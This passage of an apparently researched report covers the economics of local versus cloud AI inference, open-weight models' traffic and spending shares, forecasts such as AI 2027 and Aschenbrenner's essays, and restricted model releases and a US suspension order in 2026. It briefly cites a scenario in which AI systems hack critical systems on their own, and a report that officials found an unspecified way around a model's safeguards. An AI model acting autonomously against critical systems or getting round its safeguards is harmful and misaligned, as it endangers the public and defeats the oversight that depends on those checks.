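Query length matters just as much. The energy measurement used long queries, with 32,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output. Such a query would cost 26 cents at the list price of the later Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The queries behind the $0.009 average must have been much shorter or heavily discounted. For someone who sends 100 long queries a day at full price, the Mac pays for itself in four and a half months. Light users would save very little by buying a machine for this purpose, but heavy users of agents might save a lot if the local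 model is good enough for their work.

### A firm that changed its coding agent

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) follows one developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics company, through two 28-day periods. In the first, the developer used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and then 4.8. In the second, they used Opencode, an open-source agent, with the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2. The GLM models were compressed to 4 bits and ran on four of the company's own NVIDIA Blackwell chips.

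| | Claude, through the API | GLM, on-premises |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 15.3 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.57 | $2.83 |
| Total for 28 days | about $8,700 | about $2,600 |
| Lines of code added | 75,738 | 80,258 |
| Commits that were repairs | 45.9% | 74.9% |

Claude cost less per token because 99.3 percent of its input repeated text that Anthropic had already processed, and Anthropic charged 90 percent less for repeated text. But it cost more in total because Claude Code processed 17 times as many tokens.

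The on-premises figure assumes that other teams share the chips and pay for their part. After adding labour and other operating costs, Peng and colleagues estimate that running GLM on-premises cost 40.1 percent less than the API when the chips were shared, but 43.8 percent more when the company reserved them for this work.

The local set-up also produced more code that needed fixing. Three quarters of the commits (saved sets of changes) made with GLM were repairs. The difference held for easy, medium and hard changes. Excluding repairs, the developer made 133 commits with Claude and 92 with GLM. The study followed one developer, and the model, its compression and the agent software all changed at once, so it can't show which of them caused the extra repairs. The researchers identified repairs by searching for words such as "fix" and "bug", which is a rough method.

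Peng and colleagues replayed their data to simulate a router between the two models. Sending more work to GLM saved money but increased the share of repairs, and no routing rule was clearly better than using Claude for everything. This is less encouraging than the *Intelligence per Watt* simulation, in which routing mistakes never harmed the answers.

The study uses hourly chip prices, so a break-even calculation needs an assumed purchase price. Suppose the four-chip machine costs $250,000, and electricity and upkeep cost $2,000 every 28 days. For one developer, the saving over Claude is $8,700 − $2,000 = $6,700 per period, and the machine pays for itself after about 37 periods, or nearly three years. If the weaker model adds ten hours to the developer's work each week, valued at $40 an hour, the saving falls to $5,100 and break-even takes almost four years.

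But a firm that is satisfied with GLM doesn't have to buy chips to use it. Online hosts were charging $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for the same model. At those prices, the developer's 28 days of GLM use would have cost about $1,300, half as much as the shared on-premises chips. The next table uses the same assumptions and supposes that one machine can serve ten such developers.

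| Developers sharing the machine | Break-even against Claude | Break-even against rented GLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 years | never |
| 5 | 5.5 months | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 2.7 months | 1.7 years |

Most of the saving therefore comes from switching to a cheaper model. Owning the machine adds to the saving only when many people keep it busy. A firm that can't send its code off-site would have to ignore the last column.

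### Long tasks and ordinary machines

Most of the favourable results for local models come from short questions. In an addition to *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 245 multi-step agent tasks, an experiment they call a sanity check. The open model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 percent of one set of tasks on an Apple M4 Max and 39.7 percent on a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, but took about 11 times as long on the Apple machine. This shows that a desktop computer can run an agent with little loss of accuracy, but because both machines ran the same open model, it doesn't show that the agent is good enough to replace a closed one.

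Long inputs are a more serious problem. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) compared cloud models with open models run on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, a version Apple no longer lists. The task was to turn written descriptions into diagrams of cause and effect. The best local model, a compressed Kimi K2.5, passed 77 percent of the tests, while most of the cloud models passed between 79 and 89 percent. Kimi passed only one of the eight tests that required updating an existing diagram without damaging it. GPT-5.1 passed all eight, but OpenAI's o4-mini did no better than Kimi.

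Leitch's local models did worst at finding errors in prompts of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens. They passed between none and half of these tests, and some ran out of memory. This is one person's test in a narrow field, but coding agents need even more context. In the Pegatron study, the average request to Claude contained about 480,000 tokens. The laptop article describes the larger mixture-of-experts models as marginal beyond 64,000 tokens.

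These tests also used computers that few people own, with 128 or even 512 GB of memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 GB. A compressed model with 4 billion parameters took an average of 37 seconds per query on the phone and answered 38 percent correctly. On the M4 Max, the same model took 3.5 seconds and answered 44.5 percent correctly.

Even people who own suitable machines may not run models on them. Leitch left two local models out of the main comparison because of persistent technical failures, and wrote a guide to problems such as servers that hang and need restarting. Someone who already pays for a chatbot would need a strong reason, such as privacy or a large bill, to deal with these problems.

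## Where AI is run now

Nobody counts all AI use. Routing services publish figures on the traffic they carry, hosting companies announce their volumes, Hugging Face counts downloads, and consultants estimate where AI chips go. Almost all the use these sources record happens in data centres, and they capture hardly any use on people's own machines. On two routing services, most of the traffic shifted to open-weight models in 2026, but most of the spending still went to closed models.

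### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets programmers reach hundreds of open and closed models through a single account. It logs which model handled each request and how many tokens the request used. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues used these logs to study more than 100 trillion tokens in *State of AI* (2025). Open-weight models had reached about a third of the traffic by late 2025, and the study put their "equilibrium" share at roughly 30 percent.

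OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026. Total weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens over the same period, and open models' traffic grew from 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion. Closed models' traffic also rose, from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, so open models gained share mainly by taking on new work.

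Much of that work goes to one cheap model. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. This was 28 percent less than the week before, which implies about 108 trillion tokens that week, or some 43 percent of all traffic. Other open models handled about 60 percent of the remaining traffic. Traffic to Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65 percent in the week to 7 December, so a single week's figures can mislead.

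It is also unclear how closely OpenRouter resembles the wider market. The study of 100 trillion tokens calls the platform "representative", but its authors work for OpenRouter and one of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated that the platform handled just under 1 percent of the inference market. If that is still roughly true, OpenRouter's 78 percent is compatible with almost any open share in the whole market.

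OpenRouter's customers probably lean towards open models. Nagle says in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that the platform is meant for switching between models. Its logs also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy directly from a closed lab. The open share of all AI use is therefore probably well below 78 percent.

### Why agents inflate token counts

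A token count measures how much text a model processes. At each step, an agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model, and OpenRouter counts them again. In October 2026, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. OpenRouter distinguishes agents from people by behaviour, such as how often a customer's software calls tools and how quickly requests follow one another.

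By November, agents made 21 percent of requests but accounted for 79 percent of tokens and 54 percent of spending. If agents and people use different models, open models' share of tokens can differ from their share of requests. Suppose agents make 21 of every 100 requests and send them all to open models, while people send the other 79 to closed models. At each group's average tokens per request in October, open models would process 1.81 million tokens and closed models 0.28 million. Open models would then have 87 percent of tokens but 21 percent of requests.

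Real traffic is more mixed than this, and open models have also gained in number of requests. Mozilla found that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

### Vercel and the companies that host open models

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs a similar routing service called AI Gateway. Open-weight models' share of tokens on the service rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to 29 percent in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel's next monthly report, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), put the share at 36 percent for July. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reported 56 percent for August. Its headline is too broad, because that figure covers only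 AI Gateway.

A US export-control order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline from 12 June, which may have raised the June figure by pushing some customers towards open models. But the open share kept rising after access resumed on 1 July.

Vercel's method probably understates the share of its traffic that goes to open-weight models. The April to July figures count only traffic to four labs that serve their own open-weight models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. They leave out, for example, Alibaba's Qwen models when another company hosts them.

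The hosting companies are much bigger than the gateway. Vercel routes tens of trillions of tokens a month, while Fireworks, which runs open models for customers in the cloud, processes more than 40 trillion a day. At that rate, Fireworks would handle 280 trillion tokens in a week, more than OpenRouter carried in the last full week of November. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks's volume is twice that of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. This shows that hosted open models are a large business, but not that Fireworks is bigger than OpenAI, because the Fireworks figure is from August, five months later, and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT.

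Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) adds figures from the hosts themselves. Together AI says its traffic grew in nine months from about 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion. Fireworks says over 95 percent of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. A company is unlikely to offer such a model to strangers through a public gateway, so the gateways' figures probably exclude most of this use. Adding the hosts' totals to the gateways' may count requests twice when a gateway passes them to a host.

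All of this use is in the cloud, even though the weights are open. The rise in open models' traffic is therefore evidence about who controls the models, but it doesn't show a move to local AI. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them.

### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

Open models have a much smaller share of spending than of use. The difference follows from price:

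open share of spending = open tokens ÷ (open tokens + closed tokens × price ratio)

Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about 6 times as much per token as open models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when open models had 21 percent of tokens. At that price ratio, open models' share of spending should have been 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.79 × 6), or about 4 percent, which matches the share Nagle and Yue found.

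| Source | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, from OpenRouter data | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 73–78% | just over 25% |

On OpenRouter, open models' share of spending grew about sixfold in just over a year. Judging by the November figures, a token from a closed model still cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open model, so open models gained share through higher token volume, without the price gap closing.

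Vercel's figures for July show that open models' share of spending more than doubled in a month, almost entirely because of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Customers paid over eleven times as much per token for these two as for DeepSeek's models, and used them for some of the long agent tasks that closed labs had dominated. Closed labs still earned far more. Anthropic alone received 65 percent of all spending while handling 30 percent of tokens, and received more than 80 percent of spending on coding agents.

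These spending figures are estimates and don't come from company accounts. Vercel values each request at the lab's list price, and Nagle and Yue used the lowest price any provider charged for each model. Neither method would capture discounts negotiated by large customers. Revenue is also a poor measure of how useful free models are, since a company that runs one on its own server doesn't pay anyone for the tokens.

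### Why buyers stayed with closed models

Price and test scores don't fully explain what buyers chose in 2025. The open-weight Qwen 235B, for instance, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a science test and a coding test at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue simulated moving customers from each closed model to a cheaper open one with better benchmark scores, and estimated that doing this across the whole market would save $24.8 billion a year.

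They suggest that some customers who hadn't switched may have had good reasons that the data don't show, such as prompts tuned to one model, a need for legal recourse, or qualities that benchmarks miss. Others may not have known about newer models, or may have wrongly believed that an open model would make their data public. The study can't show how much each reason matters.

The $24.8 billion is best read as a measure of how much remains unexplained. Nagle and Yue assume the whole market behaves like one small platform, and their method counts every hidden advantage of a closed model as a missed saving. They acknowledge that customers could also have saved some of that money by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model.

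The difficulty of switching models may matter less than it appears to. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code, and in July three quarters of the larger customers moved at least a tenth of their traffic between models. Anthropic's share of spending still held up, which suggests that many customers valued what they were paying for, although a firm would have to test its prompts on a new model before switching.

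### Counting developers and downloads

Open models were already ahead of closed ones when measured by number of developers instead of tokens. In the survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, including half who used both. In such a survey, someone who occasionally tries an open model counts as much as someone who runs thousands of agents.

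The same survey found that developers at larger companies got closed models into production more often than those at small ones, but did no better with open models. Mozilla concludes that the obstacle is a lack of good tools, not a lack of money. Consistent with this, developers who had stopped using open models complained more about operational problems than those who still used them, while complaints about cost and compliance were about equally common in both groups.

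Downloads are the oldest record of interest in open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's complete history of weekly downloads, which begins in June 2020. The researchers had access to internal data with duplicates removed, and they warn that the public counts on the website are less precise.

Even an exact count of downloads wouldn't measure deployment. A hosting company could download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a student might download ten models, try each briefly and delete them. Use could even rise while downloads fell, if people switched from downloading models to renting them from a host.

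Models built from an existing one are somewhat better evidence, because they take more effort to make. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with about 200 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. But these include compressed copies as well as models retrained for a new purpose, and the count doesn't show how many are in use.

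### Deloitte's forecast for 2026

In late 2025, Deloitte forecast that inference would account for about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. It predicted that almost all AI computing would still happen in large data centres or on expensive servers owned by companies. Many people instead expected the shift to inference to move AI onto cheaper chips in phones and laptops, since answering a question takes far less computing than training a model.

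The two-thirds figure has a weak basis. Deloitte's only source for it is a January 2025 World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, then chief executive of SambaNova, which makes chips for inference. The article may be right, but Liang had a commercial interest in the growth of inference.

Deloitte gives more support for its forecast of where the computing would happen. Models that reason at length before answering can use over 100 times as much computing as a simple reply needs, and the AI processors in phones and PCs can handle only simple requests. The 100-times figure comes from NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in it, but the slow results from the iPhone test are also consistent with Deloitte's forecast.

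The money Deloitte expected companies to spend in 2026 was also heavily concentrated in data centres:

| Where | Expected value in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI data centres, including chips | $400–450 billion |
| Chips within those data centres | $250–300 billion |
| Companies' own AI servers | over $50 billion |
| Robots, drones and vehicles | under $5 billion |

Phones and PCs are missing from the table because AI processors are only a small part of their main chips. Deloitte values that part at a few dollars to tens of dollars per device. If manufacturers sold 500 million such devices in a year, each with a $20 AI processor, those processors would be worth $10 billion, about 4 percent of the lower estimate for data-centre chips. Most of them would also be idle for most of the day.

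On-premises computing is more substantial. A server with eight data-centre chips costs roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $50 billion would buy about 125,000 of them at $400,000 each. This is consistent with the earlier Deloitte survey, in which most large American companies had begun to install their own AI hardware. The $50 billion is still only about an eighth or a ninth of spending on data centres.

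Chip sales are a much better test of the forecast about location than of the forecast about inference. A chip sold to a cloud company is almost certainly in a data centre, but the company can switch it between training and inference. Sales figures alone therefore can't confirm the two-thirds share, even when the full-year totals for 2026 are available.

OpenRouter processed 25 times as many tokens in the year to November 2026 as in the year before, but the computing used to process them must have grown much less. Most of an agent's input is text that the host has already processed and stored, and small models need less calculation per token. Customers' spending on the platform rose ninefold and may be a closer guide to the growth in computing, although it also reflects changes in profit margins.

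Deloitte was less accurate about how customers would behave. It expected that companies in a "land-rush phase" would not yet prioritize combining cloud and local computing to save money. By July 2026, many were looking for savings, and Vercel attributes all of that month's 13.6 percent fall in the average token price to customers choosing cheaper models. But those customers saved money while staying in the cloud, which supports Deloitte's main prediction about where AI would run.

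### Local use leaves no traffic record

When someone runs a model on a laptop, no provider logs the request or sends a bill. Nagle and Yue call a complete measurement of open-model use "nearly impossible" for this reason. Providers also have no record of models run on a company's own servers. For example, a gateway's statistics would not include the Pegatron developer's work with GLM models on the firm's own chips.

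Researchers can count downloads of the software people use to run local models, but download counts reveal little about how much people use it. Lee and colleagues looked at downloads of llama.cpp, the program behind many local AI tools. Versions for NVIDIA's chips made up 24.3 percent of the downloads they compared, followed by Apple's at 8.7 percent and Huawei's at 6.3 percent. They call these figures an imperfect proxy for demand. One person may download every update and rarely open the program, while an office may install it once and use it all day.

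A rough calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose 10 million people each have a local model write for an hour a day at 50 tokens a second, a speed that a good laptop can reach with a suitable model. Together they would produce

10 million × 3,600 seconds × 50 tokens = 1.8 trillion tokens a day

That is less than 5 percent of what Fireworks processes. But hosts normally count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and reading made up 99 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter in October. If local users ran agents with the same ratio, their total would be 180 trillion tokens a day, more than four times Fireworks' volume. Few home computers could process that much text, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but the number of users is a guess.

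The gateways' figures leave out local use, which makes open models look less common than they are, because people can't download most closed models. The figures also leave out direct sales by closed labs, which inflates the open share. Nagle and Yue judged that, on balance, OpenRouter's data overstated the open share in 2025. There is no similar sample, even a biased one, for estimating the share of AI that runs locally.

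## Scenarios of who holds the strongest systems

Traffic and spending records cover only the models that people outside a lab can use, so they don't show what labs keep for themselves or how long governments will let companies decide who gets access. The most detailed forecasts on these questions are written scenarios, which tell a story about the next few years and explain why each event leads to the next.

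Readers can check whether an event in a scenario happened and whether it happened for the reason given. But the writers rarely give a probability for each step, and a long scenario is unlikely to come true in full even if every step is likely. If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 17 percent chance (0.8^8). Grading the steps separately is therefore fairer.

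### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Aschenbrenner expected the labs, the cloud companies and the US government to form something like a joint venture, with a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site. In his scenario, AI systems first begin to frighten officials, for example by hacking critical systems on their own. Officials then conclude that AI will be decisive in war, and that private companies can't stop Chinese spies from stealing model weights.

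Aschenbrenner wrote that his proposal need not mean literal nationalisation, and compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls the same proposal the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. The description affects how the forecast is scored, because a joint venture built on defence contracts would fulfil Aschenbrenner's forecast but might not count as nationalisation.

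In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that AGI will need data centres with no connection to outside networks, for inference as well as training. The public couldn't use a model in such a data centre through an ordinary API, so they would have little access to the strongest systems at first. He expects civilian uses to flourish once the most dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing built military bombers and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also expects open models to spread some of the benefits, with a lag of "a couple years".

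### The verdict on open models

A mid-2026 scorecard of eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions marks three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as wrong. The prediction marked wrong was that open-source AI would fade while secret algorithms gave American labs a durable advantage. The grader's evidence is that open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones and far cheaper.

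One reader objected that frontier models were still closed, that open models were well behind them, and that investors clearly believed the leading labs had an advantage worth paying for. The grader accepted that "open source fades" and "the labs have a durable advantage" are separate claims, and that the second might still be undecided. Heavy investment shows that the labs are ahead, but not that they can keep others from getting similar abilities. If anyone can download a nearly equal model months later, secrecy only delays rivals. The grader would change the verdict to "open" (undecided) if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

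Aschenbrenner expected open models to survive and be useful, so "fades" is a slightly unfair summary, but his more specific forecasts were wrong. He predicted "far more divergence" between open and closed models within a couple of years because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. He expected open models to eventually lag by around two years. In most measurements from 2026, the lag is well under one year.

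Aschenbrenner made an exception in case the labs' secrets leaked, and a defender could argue that distillation amounts to a leak. The grader replies that a lead isn't durable if rivals can copy it cheaply. This seems right for forecasting access, because a hospital can use an open model regardless of how its developer caught up. Distillation also works from a model's outputs, so securing the weights wouldn't prevent it, and a lab would have to limit who can use the model.

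### A company that keeps its best model

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that holds the strongest AI systems. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They called it their best guess, though their median dates for AGI were somewhat later than 2027, which was their single most likely year.

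| OpenBrain's model | In use inside the company | Released to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Still withheld in May 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | July 2027, as a weaker "mini" version |

In AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain says that its model Agent-2 is too dangerous to release, but mainly wants to use it for research. The better a model is at AI research, the more a company gains by not sharing it. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast, and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. A company that kept Agent-1 to itself for four months would do six months' work on algorithms, a gain of two months. With Agent-2, it would do twelve months' work, a gain of eight. Overall progress would speed up less, because about half of it comes from extra computing power.

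Competition still forces OpenBrain to release models. It releases Agent-1 after several public models, one of them open-weight, match its previous model. It releases Agent-3-mini in response to rivals' new models, which approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain can therefore hold a model back for roughly as long as its lead lasts, which Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined to be three to nine months.

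In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, while most qualitative predictions were on pace. One exception was the top American company's lead, which seemed to be zero to two months. By the scenario's logic, a company with that lead couldn't have held a model back for long. AI also sped up research less than expected, which weakens the motive for withholding a model.

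The grading doesn't directly cover release or internal use, but one reader commented that they had expected OpenBrain's real counterpart to keep a model like Agent-1 to itself for at least four months. Instead, the reader wrote, the public now seemed to get the best coding agents about a month late, though the reader admitted that this was partly speculation. Soon afterwards, in April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to offer to the public.

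The scenario covers open models much less. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises it for not mentioning them at all, which is mostly fair, although an open-weight model does help prompt the release of Agent-1. In the story, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and merges its best researchers into a single collective. In reality, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek spent 2026 competing with one another and publishing weights that anyone could download. This is probably the scenario's most important error so far for most people's access to AI.

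### Five futures from a think tank

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios with two endings each. They vary in whether using AI to speed up AI research brings fast or only gradual progress, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. CFG did not try to pick the most likely future and wants policymakers to test their plans against all of the scenarios. One of the ten endings will probably resemble whatever happens, so a match is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was right. Checking the assumptions that lead to each outcome is more useful.

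In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, progress stalls and investors lose interest. Developers then focus on making models smaller, and by late 2026 capable models run on phones and laptops without an internet connection. Small models did improve a great deal in 2026, but frontier models improved too. Strong local models therefore don't require a plateau, though a plateau might give buyers less reason to pay for cloud models.

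"Big AI" describes a shift away from open models. The leading American open-source company falls behind, and investors persuade it to sell its best models and give away only older or smaller ones. After a wave of deepfakes, the US restricts open models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times the figure that *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4. In one ending, Europe builds a competitive open model. In the other, five American companies dominate the market and threaten to leave Europe.

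This scenario depends heavily on China being more than a year behind by early 2027, but the strongest open models of 2026 were Chinese and only months behind. An American law can't remove weights that a Beijing company has published, but it could stop American firms from releasing their own, which would leave users of open models more dependent on Chinese developers.

The "Diplomacy" scenario most closely resembles the restricted releases of 2026. In it, companies use models without safety restrictions to speed up their own research, and sell the public noticeably weaker products. Sales teams push for competitive releases while safety teams urge caution. Tests of an American model then reveal hidden risks, and governments become involved in deciding what companies may release.

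### Why internal use might come first

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the fullest argument that the strongest systems will stay inside companies. It gives two reasons why companies may come to prefer internal deployment to selling access.

A company might keep its strongest system to itself because using it could be worth much more than selling access. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive staff, and a system that could replace them might give a lab with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions. Competitors can also be customers, so a lab that sells its best system helps them catch up, which would be a serious mistake if the first company to reach AGI wins most of the market. Stix and colleagues conclude that companies may cut back outside access and might never release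 some of the systems they use internally. Lambert makes a milder forecast, that labs will put new models in their own products before offering them through APIs.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge they had little evidence about actual practice. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The company also finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it may never sell the systems it builds along the way.

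These cases show that companies delay releases, but not that they do so to keep an advantage. Stix and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine as cautious, and a lab that spends months testing a model will have it internally during that time. Companies should also have a stronger strategic motive to delay releases as models get better at AI research, so examples from 2022 are a poor test of that motive.

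A company's internal version of a model can also be more useful than the public one, even when both have the same weights. Labs experiment with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request, and can give a model access to their own code and computing power. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic's scientists used an unrestricted model to speed up their protein design work about tenfold.

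Outsiders have few ways to find out about companies' internal use of AI systems. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies' legal duties mostly begin when they release a system externally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals and found that most use the word "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use, but regulators would have to adopt that reading. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI institute before deployment, but counts only external deployment, so in May 2027 the British government has still not been informed. The White House gives Britain and other close allies limited access to Agent-3 only in August.

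### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a 244-page report on the model, the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Anthropic gave access to a group called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Willison, who quotes the announcement on his blog, thought this was a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic said it eventually wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", once it had better safeguards.

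OpenAI soon did something similar. On 7 May, it began giving a small group of vetted security teams a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that draws on CNBC and other outlets. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing".

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
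| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted security teams |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Selected organisations |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after a government order |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | The public |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of its class. Fable 5 has new safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology.

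By the end of the year, the public version, Fable 5.2, and the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, were the same model and differed only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions, and security teams can also do so on some of Anthropic's cheaper models. By default, users of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so it can check for misuse.

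In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps the strong model and sells a weaker one. Anthropic, by contrast, gives the public nearly all of the same ability for ordinary work and puts only certain uses off limits. The comparison covers only models that Anthropic sells to someone, so it can't show what the company was using internally by then.

### Control without nationalisation

The US government's order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, the company had to switch the models off for every customer. It believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe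 releases, but wanted a clear legal process. It also argued that the same standard would halt almost all new models.

The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models. The commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the controls.

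Officials dealt with OpenAI more informally. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the first time the US government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a model's launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government also approved the roughly 20 companies that received the preview. But a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that companies needed no permission and that release decisions were entirely theirs. An executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing and sets up a voluntary scheme in which companies can show the government a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it.

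Aschenbrenner correctly expected that hacking abilities would alarm officials and that companies would cooperate in ways that were voluntary mostly in name. He also compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, as the director of the CIA did in June 2026. Earlier that year, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, the defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. But Aschenbrenner's central prediction was a joint national project, and the scorecard found none by mid-2026. It left the prediction open because the deadline had not passed.

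*AI 2027* came closer to predicting the form of control. In its scenario, the president considers nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, but advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The government settles for stricter security terms in a contract. It later draws up a plan to seize the data centres of weaker companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The events of June 2026 did not go nearly that far.

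For customers abroad, formal ownership may matter less than the risk of losing access within hours. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. CFG had imagined American companies using the threat of withdrawal against Europe, but in June the American government cut off access against the company's wishes.

### What pushes models out

Opponents of the internal-first view can point out that these restrictions were brief. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone 13 days after the limited preview. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes an earlier company blog post, which said that government-controlled access should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from the people defending computer systems. This is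 what one would expect from a company that needs sales to pay for its next model and has rivals a month or two behind.

Those 13 days leave out the time when only OpenAI had the model. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's whole wait, from the end of training Mythos to the release of Fable 5, was nearly four months. OpenBrain waits about as long between Agent-3 and its mini version, although Anthropic spent part of its wait testing safeguards and sharing the model with partners.

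Competition also pushes a lab to release its best model only if rivals sell something comparable. If two leading labs both kept their best models for research, neither would lose customers to the other's hidden model. Open-weight developers would still limit how much the labs could hold back, because customers would start to leave once a free model matched what the labs were selling.

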